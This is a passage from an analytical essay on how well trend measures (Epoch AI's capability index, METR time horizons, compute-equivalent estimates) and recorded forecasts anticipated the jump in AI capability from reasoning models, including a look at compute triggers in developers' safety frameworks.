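Suppose the ordinary model answers 50% of the questions correctly and the reasoning model 75%, so R = 3. The gain is 38 if tenfold compute doubles the odds, 10 if it triples them, and 6 if it quadruples them. Small errors in the slope of the old curve therefore greatly change the estimated gain.

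Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI's models. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, whereas o1 most likely took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate around 10.

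Ho and Berg call parts of their method "quite suspicious". They had few models to fit, some scores may be contaminated, and they had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. o3, for example, may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok models had too few data points for a good curve. DeepSeek had also partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3 isn't a clean example of a model without reasoning training.

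One of the biases is known to lower the estimated gain from reasoning. The newer GPT models in the fit had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger than 9. The estimate also depends on how long the reasoning model was allowed to think, since larger thinking budgets tended to produce larger gains. A very large gain may also correspond to a pretraining run that is impossible because there isn't enough text for it.

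A gain of 9 also applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, and the gain is 1 by definition on tasks where reasoning doesn't help. A single factor therefore can't correct an old compute curve for every task.

### How much came from longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so the effect of training can be separated from the effect of longer thinking. Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic had made the model by adding reasoning training to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking then measures the effect of training, and the further gain from turning on extended thinking measures the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale, so a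 tenfold total gain would be the product of two gains of about 3.2-fold each.

Toby Ord thinks this gives training too much credit. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of its improvement came from using more inference compute. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, extended that trend down to the length of the older model's answers, and compared the two models at that length.

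| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's comparison treats length more fairly, but it fits a straight line to a few points, and scores can't follow a straight line all the way to 0 or 100%. It also measures gains in percentage points, whereas Epoch AI measures them in equivalent compute. Both analyses depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet being the right starting point. If Anthropic also improved the base model, reasoning training would account for an even smaller share of the gain than Ord estimates.

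The more basic problem is that the contributions of training and longer answers depend on each other. Neither analysis includes a score for the old model when its answers are as long as the new model's. Suppose that longer answers would have raised the old model's MATH score by only 3 points, because it hadn't learned to use them. If we count the longer answers first, they add 3 points and training adds another 31. If we count training first, it adds 6 points and longer answers add another 28. Training's share of the same 34-point improvement is therefore either 91% or 18%, depending on the order.

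For a forecaster, Ord's result is mainly a reason to add inference compute to the equation, since using 30 times as many tokens also costs about 30 times as much per question. It doesn't mean that developers could have had most of the gain without reinforcement learning.

### GPT-4.5 as a comparison

OpenAI also scaled up pretraining without adding reasoning training. GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, was its largest model at the time. OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it used to train the model, but Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the company's version numbers meant about ten times as much pretraining compute. In its announcement, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks earlier, which was run at its high reasoning-effort setting.

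| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Multilingual knowledge questions | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests, so pretraining was still improving scores. Its 18-point gain on GPQA was large, but it still scored below o3-mini, a much smaller model with reasoning training, on science, mathematics and software repairs. It did better than o3-mini on multilingual knowledge and freelance software jobs. A forecaster with the right pretraining curve could have predicted GPT-4.5's scores fairly accurately and still been badly wrong about the best AIME score in early 2025.

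The table also allows a rough version of the compute-equivalent calculation, based on an actual large pretraining run. Suppose GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. On GPQA, GPT-4.5's odds of a correct answer were 2.2 times GPT-4o's, and o3-mini's were 3.4 times GPT-4o's. If the odds on each benchmark kept rising with compute at the rate seen between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, pretraining alone would need about 40 times GPT-4o's compute to match o3-mini on GPQA and about 270 times to match it on AIME. If GPT-4.5 used only five times GPT-4o's compute, those figures fall to about 13 and 50.

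A line through two models is a very crude curve, and GPT-4.5 surely differed from GPT-4o in more than compute. OpenAI had also improved its reasoning methods since o1, so these figures should be higher than Epoch AI's estimate for o1. Both calculations still imply that matching a reasoning model by pretraining alone would have taken a far larger increase in compute than reasoning training did.

### Would compute-based rules have required tests of o1?

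In their safety frameworks, developers use compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. The three best-known frameworks in 2024 all referred to effective compute, which is raw compute adjusted for better methods, and each also had a second trigger for testing.

| Framework | Compute trigger | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (December 2023) | More than 2 times the effective compute | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
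| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | 6 times the effective compute | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic (September 2023) | 4 times the effective compute | Three months |
| Anthropic (revised October 2024) | 4 times the effective compute, judged by tests in risky fields | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |

Only OpenAI's framework applied to o1, but the others are useful for comparison. With at most 1.2 times GPT-4o's training compute, o1 would have triggered none of these rules if they had counted raw compute, but all of them if they had counted a compute-equivalent gain of 9.

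The gain has to be measured in the fields these frameworks cover, though. Biology is one of the main ones, and on GPQA's biology questions, o1's odds of a correct answer were only 1.4 times GPT-4o's. If tenfold compute multiplies those odds by 2.2, as it may have done between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, o1's gain in biology is equivalent to using about 2.7 times the compute. That would exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

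Another problem is that, before testing a new model, a developer can calculate effective compute only from methods whose value it already knows. On that basis, o1 would again have come out at about 1.2 times GPT-4o. The figure of 9 times comes from benchmark scores, so the developer has to run some tests before it can use the rule to decide whether to run more. This can still work if the developer runs cheap automated tests first and expensive tests later, which is roughly how Anthropic's revised rule operates.

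OpenAI's clause about algorithmic breakthroughs covered o1 regardless of its compute, and the company published its safety evaluations on the day it released o1-preview. Rules based on time don't require an estimate of effective compute either, but they can be slow. If the interval had started at GPT-4o's release in May 2024, a three-month rule would have required new tests before o1-preview came out in September, but a six-month rule would not have required them until November.

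## What trends over time showed, and when

A time-trend forecast needs a measure that covers several years of models, but it doesn't need an estimate of how much extra compute a new training method is equivalent to. Few benchmarks last that long. AIME, for example, became too easy within about a year of GPT-4o's release. Most of the evidence on whether progress sped up therefore comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, which cover a longer period.

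### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't separate models that all score near zero or near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by stitching many benchmarks together on one scale. The method is item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. If a model scores p on a benchmark whose parameters are known, its capability is

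C = D + log(p/(1 − p))/α

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a steepness of 0.1, and a new one has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. An older model scores 73% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 130. A newer model scores 50% on the new benchmark, which gives it 150. We can compare the two models even though they never took the same test, because other models took both, which puts the two benchmarks on one scale. Nobody knows any of the parameters beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them all at once by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores.

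Epoch AI's capability scale has an arbitrary zero point and unit, set by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A 15% higher score therefore doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable. Even treating each point as an equal step assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same shape.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

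P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for a task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, about 80% on a 15-minute task and about 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 15 minutes.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model spends on them, which is usually much less. The model's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks of that length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, such as a new contractor, so someone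 who knew the code might finish a two-hour task much faster.

METR's formula has the same form as the one for the ECI, with the logarithm of task length in place of estimated difficulty.

### Epoch AI's evidence for a faster trend

In Epoch AI's best fit, the record ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out and fitted two straight lines that had to meet. It tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point and chose the one that gave the smallest errors.

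A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two extra parameters. Under two standard penalties for those parameters, the bent line was still preferred by factors of about 6 and 14. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 points at random, the bent line was preferred 80% to 90% of the time. But the size and date of the speed-up were uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times and March 2023 to August 2024. In METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

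This analysis did not consider smooth acceleration, which could produce much the same data points. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight trend shapes fit four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The shapes were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen smoothly. The most extreme of these curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

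To compare the shapes, Epoch AI fitted each one to the models released up to a given date and measured its prediction errors over the next six months. It then added the next model and repeated this. The separate lines had the smallest errors on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so the comparison doesn't establish an exact growth rate.

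A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break in the trend.

This procedure imitates forecasting but still involves hindsight. On the ECI, the first fits stopped at June 2024, before any reasoning model was public. A real forecaster at that date would have had no reason to draw a second line, and no data points for it.

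With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The reasoning trend line runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which scored half a point above the line. Extended to late September 2026, the line reaches 166, the score Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra, which was out by then. The match is approximate, because revisions to the index can move a model's score by about a point. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 161.1 in the earlier data to 162 in Lee's. Still, the steeper pace had lasted about two years, which rules out a pure level shift on this index and counts against a catch-up phase that ended in early 2026.

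### METR's doubling times

In March 2025, METR released its time-horizon series, which showed that the length of task the best models could do had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, METR published version 1.1, which had more tasks and used different software to run them. METR re-estimated the figures for 14 models and kept the old figures for the earliest models.

| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
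|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. A forecast therefore depends heavily on the period the forecaster chooses, and a shorter period leaves fewer models to fit. METR gives no confidence interval for the doubling times since 2024. For the period since 2023, its 95% intervals were 129 to 211 days in version 1 and 107 to 161 days in version 1.1.

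A jump within the chosen period also makes the fitted line steeper. If the horizon had jumped once in late 2024 and otherwise grown at its old rate, a single line fitted to 2024 and 2025 would still show a short doubling time. The 89-day figure is good evidence that models got ahead of the old trend, but on its own it doesn't show that the gap would keep growing.

The measurements soon reached the limits of the task set. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

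### A higher level or a faster pace

The size of the break is easiest to see by extending the old line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 on 20 June 2024. By 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro came out, 1.48 years had passed, so a forecast at 6 points a year gives

130.0 + 6 × 1.48 ≈ 139

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1, 16 points more. That is four-fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it put the record 2.7 years ahead of the old pace.

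The lines Epoch AI fitted to the two groups of models show that this lead came from both an initial jump and a faster pace. On 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview was released, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. By December 2025, the gap had grown to 14.4 points, so the initial jump accounts for about a third of the lead and the faster pace for the rest.

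The ECI can separate the two effects because its reasoning line covers 21 months; a shorter window is often not enough. In version 1.1, METR estimated a horizon of 121 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 222 days later in November 2025.

Suppose that reasoning training had produced only a level shift, which o3 already reflected, and that progress then continued at the old pace. The horizon in November should have been

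121 × 2^(222/196) ≈ 265 minutes

If the pace had permanently risen to one doubling every 89 days, it should have been

121 × 2^(222/89) ≈ 680 minutes

The measured 320 minutes is closer to the first prediction, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes and includes both predictions. At these rates, the predictions would take about eleven months to move as far apart as the ends of that interval. The interval for o3, from 74 to 201 minutes, adds uncertainty, though some of the error cancels because both models attempted the same tasks.

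The doubling time also depends on the starting model. The horizon doubled every 158 days from o3 to Opus 4.5, but every 113 days if the trend starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out seven weeks before o3 and had a horizon of 60 minutes. In March 2026, after publishing these estimates, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so its current values may differ somewhat.

### Why the bend comes before o1-preview

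The timing of the acceleration counts against reasoning models as its cause. Epoch AI estimates that it began five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model the public saw. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before that release.

Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI's fit required its two lines to meet, so it could only approximate a jump by starting the steeper line early. The separate lines in Epoch AI's later analysis show how large this effect can be. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other line in February 2024. A sudden jump in September 2024, followed by faster progress, could therefore easily appear as a bend that spring.

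The date of the bend also depends on very few models. Only six of the 17 record-holders in Epoch AI's first analysis came out before the bend, the first three within eight weeks in the winter of 2021–22. Only three more, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out between the bend and o1-preview.

Non-reasoning models do seem to have improved faster in 2024. Their ECI record rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. The pace of 6 points a year is therefore an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one. If 11 points a year had been the normal pace, the forecast for December 2025 would have been about 146 instead of 139, and reasoning models would have improved only about 1.3 times as fast.

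A rate of 11 points a year looks too high when compared with a longer period. GPT-4 was a large advance, and for a year no other developer got far beyond it, so a rate measured from the end of that year mostly reflects the recovery from a lull. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the ECI scores in the first analysis rose by an average of 6.3 points a year. The acceleration among reasoning models is still large by this standard, but the spring of 2024 may mark the end of the lull after GPT-4 rather than the start of something new.

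A better date for the break doesn't show how much each change contributed to it, because, as Epoch AI notes, developers began to use more inference compute, applied more reinforcement learning and taught models to write out their reasoning within the same few months. Epoch AI's split between reasoning models and other models fits the data well, but the two groups are somewhat mixed. Its September 2026 analysis counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Some of the earlier models in the other group may also have benefited from reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it learned from the outputs of an early version of R1.

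### An error that both measures could share

The way researchers built the ECI and the time horizon could explain why both started rising faster in 2024, even though the two measures seem to confirm each other. Long tasks separate models more sharply than short ones because small improvements in each step compound. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones. As the best models mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones, steady improvement could have started to look faster.

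Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Since 2024, researchers have introduced many hard tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models especially well. An index made up increasingly of such tests partly measures a different ability than it did before. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose format and emphasis stayed the same, showed no break in its trend.

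The ECI fits a separate steepness parameter, α, for each benchmark, so a test that separates models sharply doesn't automatically inflate their capability estimates. This correction is only as good as the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve shape. METR fits one slope per model across short and long tasks, so it can't make the same correction within its suite.

METR assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by estimating the relation from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of task length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both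 are tenfold increases.

The best models crossed this easy stretch mostly in 2024, so part of that year's acceleration in the time horizon is probably an artefact. In version 1.1, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 117 days. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. If ability had improved at a constant rate, the horizon should have doubled much more slowly once models left the easy stretch. It kept nearly the same pace, so ability probably improved faster in 2025. Fithian's result therefore moves some of the acceleration from 2024 to 2025, closer to when developers adopted reasoning training.

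Changes in the tests also can't explain the jump on individual benchmarks. GPT-4o and o1 were tested on the same AIME exam, and the comparison doesn't rely on an index or scale. A shared artefact could exaggerate the change in pace or shift its date, but it would be hard to explain the whole break that way.

### Tasks, human times and the top of the scale

Version 1.1 shows how much the choice of tasks matters. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for the earlier models and higher ones for the later models made the trend steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

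Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are a separate source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in those times and for failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people can't finish are harder than the times from successful attempts indicate. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

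The slope would change if the error grew with task length. If METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, which would slow the measured trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened. Long tasks also have the weakest human data. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

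Those 31 tasks are also too few to measure the newest models well. Once a model succeeds on nearly all the short tasks, its horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, depends on a handful of results from the longest ones. METR published a major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also states in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

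According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities still improved exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, though they saw improvement from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

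These results support Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration may be largest where a program can check the answer. They don't show whether progress on tasks that require judgment also sped up in 2024 or 2025, because METR has no comparable series from before the reasoning models. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### What each measure could have told an observer

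When o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, the evidence for a jump consisted of benchmark scores. METR had not yet published its time-horizon series, and the ECI did not appear until October 2025. We can still ask what these two measures would have shown had they existed earlier.

On the ECI, o1-preview scored 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6. Neither would have stood out, because the 90% interval around Epoch AI's non-reasoning line reached almost 138 at the time. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, more than three points above the interval. Someone using this line would therefore have seen the jump about three months after o1-preview's release.

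But that line includes models released as late as February 2025. A straight line through only the first five record-holders in the same data, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rises by 2.3 points a year and gives about 129 for September 2024. o1-preview would have been well above that trend, but so would the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model and scored 134.3. An observer at the time would have noticed faster progress but could not have told that reasoning models were responsible.

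The time horizon would have given an even weaker signal. In METR's original estimates, which Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, almost exactly what a doubling every 196 days gives if we start from GPT-3. Continuing at that pace from GPT-4 gives the following expectations for the first reasoning models:

| Model | Release | Expected at the old pace | Measured in version 1 |
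|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 37 minutes | 22 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 52 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 80 minutes | 91 minutes |

On METR's earlier set of tasks, both versions of o1 were below the old trend, and o3 was only slightly above it. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 30 minutes, even beat o1-preview. On version 1.1 of the tasks, o3 is far enough above the old trend to count as a jump. GPT-4 starts at 3.5 minutes on that version, so the old pace gives 52 minutes for April 2025, while METR's estimate for o3 is 121 minutes, with a lower limit of 74.

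When METR published its series in March 2025, it had noticed that the slope since 2024 looked steeper. But METR also found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A reader could reasonably have concluded that progress was fast but regular.

METR then added some important models quickly. It had estimates for o3 on the day of its public release and for GPT-5 a day before its release. Others took longer, such as DeepSeek-R1, which METR added about six weeks after its release. Running and checking an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't test every model.

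By August 2025, the pace looked somewhat faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 for earlier years. Greenblatt had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring the horizon to eight hours by then, but concluded that there had been no very large jumps. In January 2026, according to Cotra, it was still unclear whether the recent pace was faster than the long-run trend.

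Epoch AI's first estimate of the break used data up to December 2025, and METR's 89-day figure followed in early 2026. Epoch AI published its comparison of the eight curves on 16 April 2026, nineteen months after o1-preview. Anyone who compared o1's published AIME scores with GPT-4o's could tell much earlier that something had changed, but not how long the faster progress would last.

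## What forecasters expected and what happened

Recorded predictions show what people expected beforehand, which METR's and Epoch AI's trend measures came too late to do. From 2021 onwards, several groups made numerical, dated predictions about AI results, and most of their questions now have answers.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, which rewarded accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of high-school math contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compared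 the first forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought both results extremely unlikely. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. One of them, Eli Lifland, thought a looser limit might have prevented the miss on MMLU, but probably not the one on MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that worked without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026.

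The Hypermind forecasters did expect MATH scores to pass 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Scores passed 50% three years early, in a single step, when Google's Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on mathematical text, set the record on the day the 2022 question closed. When progress is this uneven, the closing date can determine whether a forecast is too low or too high. The forecast of 12.7% was too low, but it would have been too high one day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%.

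Forecasters did better once they had seen the jump. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares predictions from mid-2022 with the best scores in June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both scores were close to the middle of the range given by Steinhardt, who also made forecasts this time. The crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus did slightly better, while the Hypermind forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. Steinhardt had also listed improvements that might raise the MATH score. Most of them happened, though Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more text.

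AI forecasters don't always underestimate progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed forecasts that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By the time of the review, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and these gave weak, inconclusive evidence that the forecasts were biased towards expecting faster progress than happened.

### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were looking for a concrete question about AI progress on which they disagreed. They chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the probability at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

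Neither forecast was based on much evidence. Christiano had looked up past problems and medal thresholds, but described the number as mostly an intuition about a field Christiano had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. Commenters mainly discussed specialised theorem-proving programs. Brute-force methods suit geometry problems and some kinds of algebra, so such a program might win gold in a year with many of those problems.

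The two forecasters agreed to settle the bet in "epistemic credit", measured in bits. With Yudkowsky's probability taken as exactly 16%, the credit for each outcome is

gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit of evidence is enough to double the odds that Yudkowsky's general view is the better one. Christiano thought even that large an update might be too much, since neither of them had considered the question carefully. He also wrote in advance that a gold medal would be significant evidence that the pace of AI depends more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling, and that it would raise his probability of a very sudden arrival of powerful AI from 30% to 50%.

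A larger group made forecasts about the Olympiad in 2022 as part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI winning gold by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading-comprehension test. Across these four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

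When OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Most of the 2022 discussion had been about a different method from the one that won. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company used an experimental reasoning model and no narrow, task-specific method. The model had the same time limits as the human contestants, worked without tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. No AI solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years.

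These forecasts are only weak evidence about the reasoning jump, because forecasters made them before ChatGPT existed and missed three years of progress of every kind. Google's AlphaProof, a system built for mathematical proofs, had also helped reach the silver-medal standard in July 2024, two months before o1-preview. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called the baseline high for this reason. By then, even someone who knew nothing about reasoning models could have thought a gold medal was close.

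The tournament also tested a simple rule that extends the current trend. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, individual participants failed to beat the rule. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. This is partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly, so the result may not hold in a field where a new training method has just appeared.

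### The AI Digest survey

The forecasts closest in time to the jump come from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI. The survey drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, so some respondents made their forecasts for the end of 2025 before the announcement and others made them afterwards.

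Five of the questions were about the best benchmark score by 31 December 2025. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching a strong expert's solution. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has several hundred simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI reviewed the results in early 2026.

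| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on SWE-bench, and too low on the other two. Respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Their 80% intervals contained the result between 76% and 87% of the time on every benchmark except Cybench, where they contained it 70% of the time.

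Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because high scores might bring more scrutiny.

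Respondents had good reasons to expect a high score on SWE-bench. Programming suits reasoning models, developers compete hard on this test, and scores usually rise quickly once they are halfway to the maximum. Pimpale and colleagues used a statistical model and forecast almost the same score, 87%. The official record at the end of 2024 was 62%. AI Digest didn't count the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 because it came from the best of five attempts.

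Two of the results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the beginning and end of that year are not strictly comparable.

### Forecasts before and after o3

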